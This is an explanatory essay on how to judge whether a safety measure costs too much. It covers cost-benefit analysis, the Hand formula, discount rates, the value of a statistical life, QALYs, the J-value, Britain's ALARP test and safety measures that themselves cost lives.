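# How to Decide When a Safety Measure Costs Too Much

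## What does it mean for a safety measure to cost more than it is worth?

A safety measure is any action that lowers the probability or size of a harm, such as installing a fire door, setting a speed limit, or postponing or giving up a risky activity. Every measure costs something, usually money, but sometimes time, liberty or lives. Economists and legal scholars have long asked how to weigh that cost against the harm, and most answers start from cost-benefit analysis, which puts the gains and losses from a decision into one unit and adds them up. On this approach, a measure costs too much when its cost exceeds the expected harm it prevents.

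"Expected harm" here means the sum of all possible harms, each multiplied by its probability. A factory with a 3% chance each year of an accident that would cost £100 million has an expected harm of £3 million a year. In any given year it will lose either nothing or £100 million, and £3 million is the average over many such years or many such factories.

### The basic rule

Let *p* be the probability of the harm and *L* its size without the measure, *p′* and *L′* the same quantities with it, and *C* the cost. The rule is to adopt the measure if

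*C* < (*p* − *p′*) × *L* + *p′* × (*L* − *L′*)

The first term on the right is the fall in probability times the loss. The second is the fall in the loss times the remaining probability, because a smaller loss only helps if the accident happens. A better valve on a fuel tank contributes to the first term by making an accident less likely, and a sprinkler contributes to the second by limiting the damage.

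Suppose the factory's owner can spend £1.5 million a year on better valves, which would cut the chance of the accident from 3% to 1%. This would reduce the expected harm by 2% of £100 million, or £2 million, so the valves are worth more than they cost. A backup cooling system would also cost £1.5 million a year and would cut the chance further, from 1% to 0.5%. It would prevent only £0.5 million of expected harm, so it would cost more than it is worth.

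| Yearly figures, £ million | Cost | Chance of accident | Expected harm | Cost plus expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No measure | 0 | 3% | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Valves only | 1.5 | 1% | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| Valves and cooling | 3.0 | 0.5% | 0.5 | 3.5 |

An owner who judged the two measures as a single package would compare £3 million of cost with £2.5 million of prevented harm, reject both, and lose the valves, which were worth having. It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and accept a precaution whose extra cost exceeds its extra benefit. In *Harmful Precautions*, the legal scholar Perry (2023) imagines a risk with an expected harm of $200. A $20 precaution would reduce the expected harm to $50, and a $100 precaution would eliminate it. The $100 precaution costs less than the harm it prevents, but it isn't worth choosing over the $20 one, because the extra $80 prevents only $50 more harm.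 An owner can avoid both mistakes by judging each step at the margin, comparing the cost it adds with the additional harm it prevents.

Marginal comparison also explains why zero risk is rarely the right target. The cheap and effective steps usually come first, and each further reduction costs more and achieves less. In another of Perry's examples, a 10% chance of a $100,000 harm gives an expected harm of $10,000. Spending $4,000 halves the chance, and spending $11,000 removes it. Removing the risk completely is therefore worse than doing nothing. Often the only way to bring a risk to zero is to stop the activity that creates it, which also means losing the activity's benefits. When the last bit of risk is cheap to remove, the same rule favours removing it.

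The cost on the left of the inequality is the opportunity cost, meaning the value of the best thing the same money, time or people could have done otherwise. If the factory shuts for a month of inspections, the lost output is a cost even though nobody is billed for it. Money already spent is not a cost of continuing. The *Green Book* (2026), the UK government's official guidance on appraising public spending, tells officials to leave such sums out but to count what equipment already bought would be worth if sold or used elsewhere. When the budget is fixed, passing the test may not be enough to justify a measure. If the £1.5 million for the valves would prevent £6 million of expected harm at another site, it should go there.

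It is often useful to calculate the break-even probability, which is how likely the harm would have to be for the measure to pay for itself. For a measure that removes a risk completely, it is *C* / *L*, and for one that removes a share *s* of the risk, it is *C* / (*s* × *L*). The valves remove two thirds of the risk, so they break even at a starting probability of 2.25%. They are therefore worth their cost whether the true figure is 3% or 5%, and someone unsure between the two doesn't need to find out. (The UK government has its officials do something similar with any key assumption, under the name of "switching values".) A measure's worth also depends on which others are already in place. If the cooling system halves whatever risk is present, it breaks even at 3%, so it would just pay for itself without the valves but falls well short with them.

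### The same rule in the law of negligence

American lawyers know this reasoning as the Hand formula, after Judge Learned Hand, who expressed it in algebra in the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947). In January 1944 a barge called the *Anna C*, loaded with flour, lay at a pier in New York Harbor with five other barges tied outside her. Two men from a tug adjusted her mooring lines badly. The barges broke loose, a tanker's propeller tore a hole in the *Anna C*, and she sank. Two nearby tugs with pumps could have kept her afloat, but nobody knew she was leaking, because the bargee, the attendant who should have been aboard, had left twenty-one hours earlier.

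Hand had to decide whether the barge's owner was at fault for the bargee's absence. He wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability *P* that the barge would break away, the gravity *L* of the resulting injury, and the burden *B* of adequate precautions. Failing to take the precaution is negligent if *B* < *PL*. Hand didn't put figures on the three. He observed that wartime traffic made accidents likely and that a barge "must not be the bargee's prison", and held that the owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours. The owner therefore had to bear a third of the damage from the sinking.

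Hand's original formula compares the burden of a precaution with the whole expected loss, which is right only if the precaution removes the risk entirely. In Perry's example, a precaution lowers the chance of a $1,000 loss from 10% to 6%. The expected loss is $100, but the precaution costs $50 and prevents only $40 of it. The American Law Institute's *Restatement*, an influential summary of the law, now refers to precautions that "eliminate or reduce" a risk, though its reporters did not go as far as asking courts to compare each added burden with the resulting reduction in expected loss.

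The barge is an odd illustration of the formula. Hand accepted that the bargee could not have stopped the barge from breaking loose, because the tug's men would have ignored him, and could only have reduced the loss. In *The Hand Rule and United States v. Carroll Towing Co. Reconsidered*, Feldman and Kim (2002) therefore compare the cost of keeping a bargee aboard with the probability of the accident times the sinking damage alone, which is the second term of the inequality above. They also point out that his presence was worth paying for only because the tug's crew was careless. If properly checked lines would have held, as they assume, a bargee would have prevented nothing, much like the cooling system after the valves.

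Scholars dispute how much courts use the formula. Perry lists many American decisions that endorse it, but concedes that judges do not include it in jury instructions. Wright (2003), in *Hand, Posner, and the Myth of the "Hand Formula"*, found that Hand mentioned the formula in only eleven opinions and never used it to decide a question of negligence. It has probably influenced economists and law teachers more than verdicts.

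### Costs now, harms later

In the factory example, the cost and the harm fall in the same year. Many safety measures, however, cost money now and prevent harm decades later. Economists usually give the later sum less weight, which is called discounting. At a yearly rate *r*, the present value of an amount due in *t* years is that amount divided by (1 + *r*)^*t*. The February 2026 edition of the Green Book sets the rate, after inflation, at 3.5% for the first thirty years and somewhat lower beyond that. A benefit of £1,000 five years away therefore counts as £842 today.

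HM Treasury's *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (2026) contrasts the two usual justifications for a discount rate, which are social time preference and the return that private investors can get elsewhere. Time preference covers both impatience and the expectation that people will be richer later, so that an extra pound will matter less to them. The expectation of higher incomes is not a reason to discount health, because a year of life does not lose its value as people get richer. The UK government therefore discounts effects on life and health at only 1.5%.

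The choice of discount rate can easily decide whether a measure is worth its cost. At 3.5%, preventing an expected harm of £100 million thirty years from now justifies spending up to about £36 million today. At 7%, the rate that OIRA, the White House's regulatory office, uses in *Accounting Methods under EO 14192*, the limit is £13 million, and at the British health rate it is £64 million. In 2026 the Treasury said it would lower its standard rate to 3%, according to a news report carried by the radio station WDEZ. That would raise the £36 million limit to £41 million.

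### Paying more than the expected harm

So far we have treated a 1% chance of losing £90,000 as equivalent to a certain loss of £900. That is about right for a large company, but not for a household whose entire wealth is £100,000. The standard way to account for this difference is expected utility. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is for a person, who chooses the option with the highest average utility rather than the highest average wealth. Someone is risk-averse if each extra pound adds less utility than the one before.

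Suppose the household's utility is −1 divided by its wealth in thousands of pounds, one of the simplest risk-averse functions. Its expected utility under the gamble is 0.99 × (−1/100) + 0.01 × (−1/10), or −0.0109, the same as from a certain wealth of about £91,740. The household would therefore pay up to about £8,260 to remove the risk, roughly nine times the expected harm of £900. With a milder function, the logarithm of wealth, it would still pay about £2,280. But if the possible loss were £1,000 instead of £90,000, the expected harm would be £10, and a household with the first function would pay £10.10. Risk aversion matters when the loss is large compared with the household's wealth, and one can ignore it for small losses.

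A more cautious person should not necessarily spend more on prevention. The same household would pay only about £2,640 to halve the chance of the loss, well under half of £8,260, because if the accident happens anyway, the payment comes out of its last £10,000, where each pound matters most. Work from 1985 by Dionne and Eeckhoudt, cited in *Strategic Risk Reduction* (Chong, 2026), also indicates that greater risk aversion raises spending on making losses smaller more reliably than it raises spending on making them less likely.

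The plain rule can also fail when costs are large. In *Averting Catastrophes*, Martin and Pindyck (2015) apply the same utility function to a society that faces two catastrophes, each certain to halve its future consumption unless averted. The society would give up 40% of its consumption to avert one of them and 60% to avert both. If each costs 35% to avert, averting either one passes the rule when judged alone, yet the best choice is to avert only one, because people who have already given up 35% can less easily spare another 35%. Martin and Pindyck conclude that the plain rule is safe for projects that are small relative to the economy and not too numerous, such as a dam against local floods.

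### Where the rule can fail

Applying the rule requires knowing the probabilities. The factory example included them, but Hand (1949) wrote in *Moisan v. Loftus*, a case about a truck that skidded on ice, that statistics for estimating the probability of an injury are never available. He called attempts to calculate negligence "illusory", useful at most for showing which factor matters in a given case. That now looks too pessimistic for road accidents, whose risks insurers price every day, but it is a fair description of harms that have happened once or not at all. For those harms, some people turn instead to the precautionary principle, roughly the idea that uncertainty about a serious harm is no excuse for inaction.

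The rule also needs a common measure of cost and harm. Hand (1940), in *Conway v. O'Brien*, had already called the weighing of care against injury a "choice between incommensurables" that the law leaves to juries. In the 1970s Ford defended its decision not to fit an $11 safety feature to the Pinto, a car whose design made deadly explosions possible. *The Disaggregated Hand Formula*, an article in the *California Law Review*, reports that the company put the total cost at $137 million and the harm avoided at $49.5 million. By the plain rule Ford was right, but the jury found it negligent, and the verdict alone does not show why. The jurors may have objected to pricing deaths at all, which regulators do through the value of a statistical life (what many people together would pay for small risk reductions that add up to one expected death avoided), or to adding up thousands of $11 savings until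 the total outweighed someone's death.

An insurer that covers ten thousand independent factories like the one above will pay out an average of close to £3 million per factory each year, so its actual bill will nearly equal the expected harm. Money can also rebuild a factory. The rule works best for losses that people can repair or share, and the case for it is much weaker when they can do neither.

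Finally, the inequality leaves out harm done by the measure itself unless someone counts it as a cost. Perry imagines a bus driver who could slow down at a personal cost of $50 and spare pedestrians $500 of expected harm. The passengers are doctors and nurses on their way to a hospital, and the delay would deprive patients of care worth $480. The true cost of slowing down is therefore $530, which is more than the $500 of harm it prevents.

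## How do regulators set a limit on safety spending?

The basic rule is to compare a measure's cost with the harm it prevents. This is simple when the harm is a burnt factory, but safety regulators work mostly to prevent deaths and injuries, so they must decide how much money preventing a death is worth. American agencies use the value of a statistical life. British safety law uses a similar figure but favours safety in the comparison, so a firm may have to spend two, three or even ten times the estimated value of the benefits.

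### The value of a statistical life

Suppose 100,000 people each run a 1-in-100,000 risk of dying this year from some pollutant, and each would pay $100 to remove it. On average the pollutant will kill one of them. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent that one expected death, so the value of a statistical life in this group is $10 million. Dividing one person's payment by the fall in that person's risk gives the same figure:

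$100 ÷ (1/100,000) = $10 million

Each person here has bought a small amount of safety, as people do when they pay more for a car with better brakes, rather than named a price for a life. HM Treasury makes the same point about the British version, the "value of a prevented fatality", and adds that leaving it out of an appraisal would in effect value human safety at zero. Officials who refuse to choose a figure still imply one through their decisions. A council that pays £3 million for a road crossing expected to save one life, and turns down a similar crossing at £5 million, has set a limit somewhere between the two. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, argues for explicit figures in its review *Mortality Risk Valuation in Policy Assessment* because these implied limits vary considerably from case to case.

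Economists estimate the value of preventing a death from either what people do or what they say. Studies of what people do usually use wages. If roofers earn $400 a year more than otherwise similar carpenters, and face an extra 1-in-25,000 risk of death each year, they are accepting the risk for $10 million per expected death. Real studies use data on thousands of workers and a statistical model that separates the effect of fatal risk on pay from the effects of other factors, such as education, experience and industry. The separation is never perfect. If roofing is also dirty and cold, and the model doesn't account for that, some of the pay for dirt and cold will be counted as pay for danger. If roofers underestimate the danger, or have no other job to go to, their extra pay will understate the value.

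Surveys can reach people who don't work and can ask about the exact risk a regulator cares about, but most people find tiny probabilities hard to think about. Hammitt and Graham reviewed such surveys in 1999 and found that the amounts people offered usually rose far less than in proportion to the risk reduction. This is a serious defect because one person's answers can imply very different values for preventing a death. Someone who would pay $100 to remove a 1 in 100,000 risk of death and $120 to remove a 5 in 100,000 risk implies a value of $10 million with the first answer and $2.4 million with the second.

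The OECD pooled both kinds of evidence in a review of more than 4,000 estimates from 277 studies in 49 countries. The average values were about $1 million in low- and middle-income countries and $7.1 million to $8.5 million in OECD and other high-income countries. The OECD advises analysts to test their results against other plausible figures.

Official values are more precise than this evidence. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives a method that now yields $14.2 million, up from $9.1 million for 2012 because prices and real incomes have risen. A crash barrier that prevents one death every ten years is therefore worth $1.42 million a year. The British Department for Transport's figure has been only a little over £2 million in recent years. Americans' higher incomes are not nearly enough to explain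 the gap. Much of it probably comes from method, since the American figure rests on wage studies and the British one on a small survey from the late 1990s whose results officials have updated ever since.

### American agencies in 2026

Air pollution rules have long accounted for most of the benefits that American regulators report. When the Environmental Protection Agency tightened its limit on fine particles in 2024, it expected the new limit to prevent up to 4,500 premature deaths in 2032 and yield as much as $77 in health benefits for each dollar spent.

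In January 2026 the EPA stopped putting a money value on the health effects of fine particles and ozone. It announced the change in EPA (2026), an economic analysis of emission limits for new gas turbines, and said it would keep counting tons of emissions but would not resume the valuations until it had enough confidence in the modelling. The agency argued that single best estimates had given the public a false sense of precision. It also objected to using one national value per ton, which does not account for how far a chimney is from the nearest city, and said that health effects are especially uncertain where the air already meets the national standard.

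Two economists, one of whom used to lead the agency's work on air pollution benefits, replied in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* (Hubbell and Krupnick 2026). They point out that the agency had published confidence intervals and alternative estimates for decades, and that expert panels have repeatedly found no safe threshold for fine particles. The national standard is a policy choice, and people still die from particles at concentrations below it. They also note that the agency kept its estimates of compliance costs, even though those are uncertain.

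Their argument is much stronger. EPA says in the turbine analysis that its cost estimates are probably too high, yet it still reports them to three significant figures. If the health benefits are very uncertain, the agency can publish a wide range. A blank gives readers less information, and anyone who subtracts costs from benefits will treat it as zero. W. Kip Viscusi, who helped develop the government's method of valuing health risks more than forty years ago, called a zero value for expected lives saved "unprecedented", according to Carrier Management (2026), an insurance news site. The omission hardly matters for the turbine rule, because EPA expected the rule to save industry money overall and to cut nitrogen oxides by fewer than 300 tons in 2032, but it will matter a great deal for any rule whose main effect is on particles.

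In 2024 the Consumer Product Safety Commission told its analysts to test their results with a doubled value of a statistical life for children, about $26 million. It withdrew this guidance in February 2026 and returned to one value for all ages (Federal Register, 2026). The doubling was based on four surveys, some of parents in places such as Milan and Orlando and none about product safety. It also meant that the value would halve when a person turned 18. These are good reasons to distrust the factor of two, but parents may still value a child's safety more than their own.

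### Counting years instead of deaths

The value of a statistical life is the same whether the death averted is at 25 or at 85. Health services more often count years of life, adjusted for quality of life. A quality-adjusted life year (QALY) is one year in perfect health, and a year in a worse state counts as a fraction of a QALY. The Regulatory Policy Committee (2025), which scrutinises British impact assessments, explains in *How should Government choose between different life-saving policy options* that giving two people an extra year each at 50% quality of life is worth one QALY.

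The UK government values a QALY, equivalent to one year of life in full health, at £70,000 in 2020–21 prices. In 2024 its health department used this figure to value the benefits of raising the legal age for buying tobacco at £417 million, or nearly 6,000 QALYs. As of May 2025, NICE, the body that decides which treatments the National Health Service should pay for, used a lower limit of £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY, with exceptions for very rare diseases.

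The two figures serve different purposes. The £70,000 is an estimate of what a healthy year is worth to people. NICE has to consider a largely fixed health budget, in which money for a new drug is taken from other patients' treatment. Claxton and colleagues estimated in 2015 that the health service gained one QALY for about every £13,000 of extra spending. If that is right, a drug that costs £30,000 per QALY displaces more than twice as much health as it creates, even though patients might be willing to pay £30,000 for the benefit.

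Counting healthy years instead of deaths can change which safety measure is valued more. Suppose one measure prevents the death of someone with forty healthy years ahead, and another prevents the death of someone with five. At £70,000 a year, the first is worth £2.8 million and the second £350,000, but at a flat £2 million per death they are worth the same. Many people find the unequal values sensible but also dislike what they imply for the old. When EPA applied a "senior discount" to people over 65 in 2003, the public outcry was so strong that American agencies have avoided the idea since. The OECD also advises against adjusting for age. Adjusting for quality of life raises a similar worry about disabled people, because extending the life of someone who can never reach "perfect health" gains fewer QALYs.

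British departments vary in how they use the two approaches. The two can give similar values on average, since £2 million is about 29 healthy years at £70,000 each. Nielsen and Chilton, in *Valuing Mortality Risk Reductions and Health Improvements*, try to reconcile them by converting everything into gains in life expectancy.

### The J-value

The J-value, which Philip Thomas and colleagues introduced in 2006, also works with life expectancy but doesn't ask anyone what they would pay. It starts from a formula for the quality of life in a population:

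*Q* = *G*^(1 − *ε*) × *X*

Here *G* is yearly income per person, *X* is the average number of years people have left, and *ε*, a number between 0 and 1, measures their aversion to risk. A safety measure lowers *G* a little, because people pay for it, and raises *X* a little. The most a group should spend is the amount that leaves *Q* unchanged. For small changes, income can fall by a fraction equal to the fractional gain in life expectancy divided by (1 − *ε*). Adding up those yearly payments over everyone's remaining life gives a limit for a group of *N* people who each gain *δX* years:

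*S*max = *N* × *G* × *δX* / (1 − *ε*)

*J* is the actual cost divided by *S*max, so a measure with a *J* above 1 costs too much.

If a measure adds one day to the life expectancy of each of 10,000 people with an average income of £40,000, and *ε* is 0.8, they should spend up to about £5.5 million on it. The measure passes if it costs £4 million, which gives a *J* of 0.73, and fails if it costs £11 million, which gives a *J* of 2. The method is transparent and needs only public statistics and a life table, so it is useful for nuclear accidents. Thomas and colleagues have applied it to the Fukushima evacuation, which the next section discusses. But the difficult judgement about money and life now lies in the choice of *ε*, and the answer is very sensitive to it. If *ε* is 0.9 instead of 0.8, the limit doubles, and the measure becomes roughly worth £11 million. Published estimates of *ε* cover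 at least that range.

### How uneven past spending was

Any of these yardsticks can show whether a country gets good value from its safety spending as a whole. In the best-known study of this, Tengs and colleagues (1995) collected published cost estimates for 587 life-saving measures in the United States. Some saved more money than they cost. Others cost more than $10 billion per year of life saved. The medians, in dollars of the time, were:

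| Type of measure | Median cost per life-year saved |
|---|---|
| Medical treatment and prevention | $19,000 |
| Injury reduction | $48,000 |
| Control of toxic substances | $2,800,000 |
| All measures | $42,000 |

A year later, Tengs and Graham studied 185 of these measures, which they estimated cost the country about $21 billion a year. They calculated that moving the money to the most cost-effective ones could save about 60,000 more lives a year.

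That number became famous, and people have relied on it too heavily. The legal scholar Lisa Heinzerling pointed out that many of the expensive toxin controls on the list had never come into force, so the government had no spending on them to redirect. Cost per life-year also leaves out a measure's other benefits, such as the rivers a toxic waste rule may protect and the illness it may prevent. Still, the medians for medicine and toxins differ by more than a hundredfold, which is too large a gap for such corrections to remove entirely. The figures are thirty years old and don't describe any current budget, but they make it plausible that a country without a common yardstick will unintentionally pay far more to save some lives than others.

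### As low as reasonably practicable

In Britain, the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires employers to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable", which engineers usually call "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The courts had already explained the phrase in *Edwards v. National Coal Board* (1949). A miner had died when part of an underground roadway gave way, and the Coal Board argued that it could not afford to shore up every roadway in its mines. The Court of Appeal held that an owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. The owner may refuse a measure only by showing "a gross disproportion between them", with the risk insignificant compared to the sacrifice.

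Unlike Hand's formula, this test excuses an employer only if the cost exceeds the benefit by a wide margin, and the employer has to prove that it does. *ALARP "at a glance"*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), gives two easy cases. Spending £1 million is grossly disproportionate if it saves five workers from bruised knees, but not if it prevents an explosion that could kill 150 people.

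Most employers never calculate whether a safety measure is worth its cost. Where an industry has recognised good practice, HSE expects firms to follow it and will not accept a cost-benefit analysis as an argument for doing less. Firms do the calculation for complicated plants and new technologies.

It also applies only to a middle range of risks. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) divides risks into three bands. A yearly chance of death above about 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public, is unacceptable in ordinary circumstances, whatever the activity's benefits. Below about 1 in a million, the risk is broadly acceptable, and HSE doesn't usually press for more. Between those limits, a risk is tolerable if the firm has made it as low as reasonably practicable. The upper limit protects a single worker in great danger even when the total expected harm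 is small and the remedy expensive, which no value of a statistical life can do.

The courts have not said how far costs must exceed benefits to be grossly disproportionate, and HSE has no formula for it. Its nuclear inspectors start from factors that HSE put to the inquiry into the Sizewell B power station in the 1980s. For risks to workers, costs could be up to three times the benefits before they counted as grossly disproportionate. For risks to the public, the factor was 2 when the risk was low and 10 when it was high. *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, an older HSE guide for hazardous industrial sites that has since been withdrawn, used a similar scale, from 1 or 2 near the broadly acceptable band to at least 10 at the edge of the unacceptable one.

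Suppose a measure costs £1 million and its safety benefits are worth £0.4 million. The cost is 2.5 times the benefit, and whether that is too much depends on which test the regulator uses.

| Test | Highest cost the firm must bear | Must it adopt the £1 million measure? |
|---|---|---|
| Plain cost-benefit analysis | £0.4 million | No |
| Factor of 2 (low risk to the public) | £0.8 million | No |
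| Factor of 3 (workers) | £1.2 million | Yes |
| Factor of 10 (high risk to the public) | £4 million | Yes |

The spending limit can be low even with a factor of 10. HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* works through the example of a chemical plant where an explosion would kill 20 people and injure 340, some of them permanently. Engineers put the chance of an explosion at 1 in 100,000 a year, and the plant will run for 25 years, so the chance that it ever explodes is about 1 in 4,000. Using casualty values from 2003, removing the risk is worth only £9,283. Multiplying by 10 gives about £93,000, which is roughly the most that HSE would expect the company to spend. This result depends heavily on the probability, which is the number engineers know least well. If the true figure were 1 in 10,000 a year, the limit would be about £930,000.

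### Is it right to tilt the scale?

An economist will object that a regulator who demands the £1 million measure in the table is wasting £0.6 million. The demand may even lead to more deaths. If each death averted is valued at £2 million, the measure's £0.4 million of benefits represents 0.2 expected deaths averted. The same £1 million would avert 0.5 if it could buy safety elsewhere at £2 million per death averted. Jones-Lee and Aven (2011), in *ALARP*, try to resolve this conflict between the British principle and conventional cost-benefit analysis.

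The objection is strongest where one budget pays for both measures, as on a publicly funded railway or in a health service. It is weaker for a chemical company. If HSE did not make the firm spend the £1 million, the money would go to shareholders, customers or staff, and hardly any of it to road crossings, so most of the 0.3 lives would not be saved. Making the firm spend it would still deprive people of things they value more than the extra safety.

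Defenders of the tilt usually say that one accident with a hundred deaths is worse than a hundred accidents with one death each. Big accidents do frighten people and can close an industry, but it is less clear that people want to pay more per life to prevent them. When Jones-Lee and Loomes (1995) surveyed people about safety on the London Underground, they found little support for a premium based on the number killed at once, though people did value preventing a death on the Underground about 50% more than preventing one on the roads. That would justify a factor of about 1.5 in such a setting, which is far below 10.

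A better argument for a wide margin is that the estimates are biased. The firm that would have to pay usually supplies the figures, and it gains if the estimated costs are high and the estimated risks are low. Hubbell and Krupnick observe that even honest cost estimates tend to be too high, because no one can foresee the cheaper methods that people will find once they have to. According to HSE's checklist, inputs may be uncertain by a factor of three or more, and a firm that exceeds the permitted disproportion by less than that has not made a compelling case. Regulators should correct the bias if they can measure it, but if they can't, it is sensible to ask for a wide margin.

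The casualty figures also leave out harms such as evacuation, contaminated land and the fear of people who live nearby. If avoiding an evacuation adds £0.7 million to the expected benefits of the measure above, they rise to £1.1 million and the measure passes without the factor. But HSE already allows firms to count avoided evacuations and clean-up as benefits, and then applies the factor to the total. An analyst who includes these harms in the benefits and then multiplies by 10 to allow for them counts them twice.

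It therefore makes most sense to base the factor on the quality of the evidence. It should be large when the firm's numbers are poor and important harms are unpriced, and it should shrink towards 1 as the numbers improve. HSE instead bases it on the size of the risk. Large risks often have poor evidence, since the worst industrial accidents are rare and hard to estimate. But a well-documented high risk, like that of falls from roofs, needs less of a margin for error than a badly understood one.

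### Income and consent

All of these values depend on what people can afford. The OECD calls income perhaps the most important determinant of the value of a statistical life, and suggests that countries without good studies of their own scale a group average by their income per head. A $2 million dust filter that would prevent one expected death in a village near a mine would be well worth buying at $7.1 million per death, a figure for rich countries, but not at $1 million.

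Whether this is unjust depends on who pays. If the villagers themselves would have to buy the filter, a regulator who insists on the rich-country figure makes them give up food or schooling that they need more. That defence of the low value fails if a foreign mining company pays, because the villagers then give up little or nothing. The low value just lets the company spend less on protecting them because they are poor. Within a single country, governments mostly avoid the issue by using one value for everybody, so a safer road counts equally in rich and poor districts. The OECD accepts that a common value can also be right across several countries, such as those in the European Union.

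Another problem is that some people never consented to the risk. A roofer has accepted extra pay for extra danger, however constrained the choice was, but a family living next to a refinery has agreed to nothing and receives nothing. If the family has a right not to be put at risk, regulators should ask how much it would demand to accept the danger, not how much it would pay to escape it. Standard theory predicts that the two sums will be almost equal for tiny risks, but surveys find that they differ. A meta-analysis by Tuncel and Hammitt (2014), covering many kinds of goods, found that people on average demand about three times as much to give something up as they would pay to get it.

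A disproportion factor of 2 or 3 could account for that gap, although HSE bases its factors on the courts' wording, not on this argument. The upper limit on individual risk also helps, because it doesn't depend on anyone's willingness to pay. Neither means that the people exposed have consented to the risk. No regulator could get consent from everyone downwind of a chimney, and requiring it would stop nearly all industry and traffic.

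### Why the figure fails for large risks

The $10 million figure is estimated from how people trade money against risks of death of 1 in 10,000 or less. People who are new to the figure often mistake it for the sum a person would pay to avoid certain death. Most people don't have $10 million, and the amount they would pay doesn't keep rising in proportion to the risk as the risk gets larger.

A simple model shows by how much. Suppose a person's lifetime wealth, including future earnings, is $2 million, and the person ranks prospects by the chance of survival multiplied by wealth to the power of 0.2. This is the J-value formula with *ε* set to 0.8 and the chance of survival in place of life expectancy. It gives no value to money left at death. The table shows the most this person would pay to remove a risk of death and the least they would accept to take one on.

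| Risk of death | Risk × $10 million | Would pay at most | Would accept at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | $100 | $100 | $100 |
| 1 in 100 | $100,000 | $98,000 | $103,000 |
| 1 in 10 | $1 million | $819,000 | $1.39 million |
| 1 in 2 | $5 million | $1.94 million | $62 million |
| Certain | $10 million | $2 million | No sum is enough |

Multiplying the risk of death by a fixed value per life works well for risks up to about 1 in 100. Beyond that, the amount a person would pay to avoid the risk is limited by what they own, while the compensation they would demand to accept it grows without limit. A regulator who values a 50% risk of death at $5 million is therefore using a number that matches neither amount.

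An official therefore can't choose which value to use from the number of expected deaths alone. A 1-in-100,000 risk to 100,000 people and certain death for one of them both amount to one expected death, but the evidence behind the $10 million figure applies only to the first. (A later section discusses whether the figure can be extended to global catastrophes, which put everyone at risk at once.) The Green Book, HM Treasury's guidance, accordingly says that its values are not meant for emergencies or rescues. A mine's owner and the state will spend far more than £2 million per person to rescue trapped miners, and the Green Book doesn't advise against this.

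## What if the measure itself costs lives?

Some safety measures cause deaths as well as preventing them. An official can reject such a measure without putting a price on life if it causes more deaths than it prevents. This comparison is hard to make in practice because the deaths a measure causes often happen in another industry or years later, and the people deciding on the measure may not be responsible for them.

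### Comparing one risk with another

The usual terms come from *Risk vs. Risk* (Graham and Wiener, 1995). A measure reduces a "target risk" but may create or increase a "countervailing risk". To do a risk-risk analysis, one lists both, works out who bears each, and compares the total harm with and without the measure.

In *Looking Beyond ALARP*, the chemical engineer Trevor Kletz (2004) describes how the company ICI was moving a dilute solution of a chemical 200 miles by road and could have saved 80% of the cost by moving a concentrate. The concentrate was corrosive, so a crash that split the tank might injure or kill someone, and some of his colleagues wanted to go on paying to move the dilute solution. But the dilute solution took up more space and needed more lorry journeys. About 3,500 people were dying on British roads each year, and on average fewer than one of them died from the contents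 of a tanker carrying chemicals or petrol. Kletz calculated that moving the concentrate would prevent one death in an ordinary road accident every twelve years, and the company switched.

Asking who bears each risk matters because a measure can move a danger without reducing it. After an explosion killed 28 people at a chemical works in Flixborough in 1974, the owners rebuilt it around a safer process that used phenol. But workers elsewhere had to make the phenol, by a method that Kletz considers at least as hazardous as Flixborough's old process.

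The analysis sometimes supports the safety measure. Kletz also describes pipeline inspections by helicopter, where someone sensibly asked whether the flights killed more people than they saved, and calculations showed that they did not. A fair analysis also counts any other risks the measure happens to reduce, because looking only for harmful side effects makes almost every measure look worse than it is.

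Some of the risks a safety measure creates are easy to discover in advance. Aid agencies advised people in Bangladesh to drink groundwater because sewage often contaminated the surface water. The groundwater contained arsenic. The agencies could have tested the water, but according to a report that Kletz cites, they had done no studies to check.

### When the expense alone costs lives

A measure can also cause deaths just by being expensive. Somebody pays for it through higher prices, higher taxes or lower wages, and people with less money spend less on their own health and safety. In 1992 the White House's budget office suspended its review of a workplace rule on air contaminants because it thought the rule might cause more deaths than it prevented. Congress's auditors objected that nobody had shown that a loss of income causes deaths.

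Poor people die younger than rich people, but illness also makes people poor, and education may make them both richer and healthier. Early studies estimated the effect of income on mortality directly from the correlation between the two. *Death by Regulation* (Broughel and Viscusi, 2017) converts their American estimates to 2015 prices, which gives one extra death for every $8 million to $26 million of lost income. When V. K. Smith and colleagues added more controls to one of these data sets in 1994, the estimated effect shrank to a tenth of its size and was no longer statistically significant. Lotteries offer a cleaner test because winners are no healthier than losers to begin with, but the results conflict. One study of Swedish players found that winning lowered the chance of dying, and a later one found no effect on adult mortality.

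Viscusi (1994), in *Mortality Effects of Regulatory Costs and Policy Evaluation Criteria*, avoided the correlation with an indirect method:

spending per induced death = value of a statistical life / share of each extra dollar that people spend on health

Suppose people spend ten cents of each extra dollar on health, and that at the margin $10 million of health spending saves one life, because that is what they are willing to pay to save one. A measure that costs them $100 million will make them cut health spending by $10 million, and one more person will die.

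Broughel and Viscusi (2021) used this method in *The Mortality Cost of Expenditures* and estimated the figure for 2019 at between $83.1 million and $133.8 million. In *The Cost-Per-Life-Saved Cutoff for Safety-Enhancing Regulations*, Lutter, Morrall and Viscusi (1999) had estimated only $15 million, or about $25 million in 2015 prices, because they also assumed that people who lose income smoke and drink more. Broughel and Viscusi dropped that assumption after other research found that some of these habits increase with income.

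These differences can determine whether a measure saves lives overall. Suppose a measure prevents 10 deaths, directly causes 3, and costs $1 billion. If we assume that every $100 million spent leads to one death, the expense causes another 10, so the measure causes 3 more deaths than it prevents.

| Estimate | Spending per induced death | Deaths from the $1 billion cost | Net lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
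| Lutter, Morrall and Viscusi, in 2015 prices | $25 million | 40 | −33 |
| Broughel and Viscusi, low | $83.1 million | 12 | −5 |
| Assumed above | $100 million | 10 | −3 |
| Broughel and Viscusi, high | $133.8 million | 7.5 | −0.5 |
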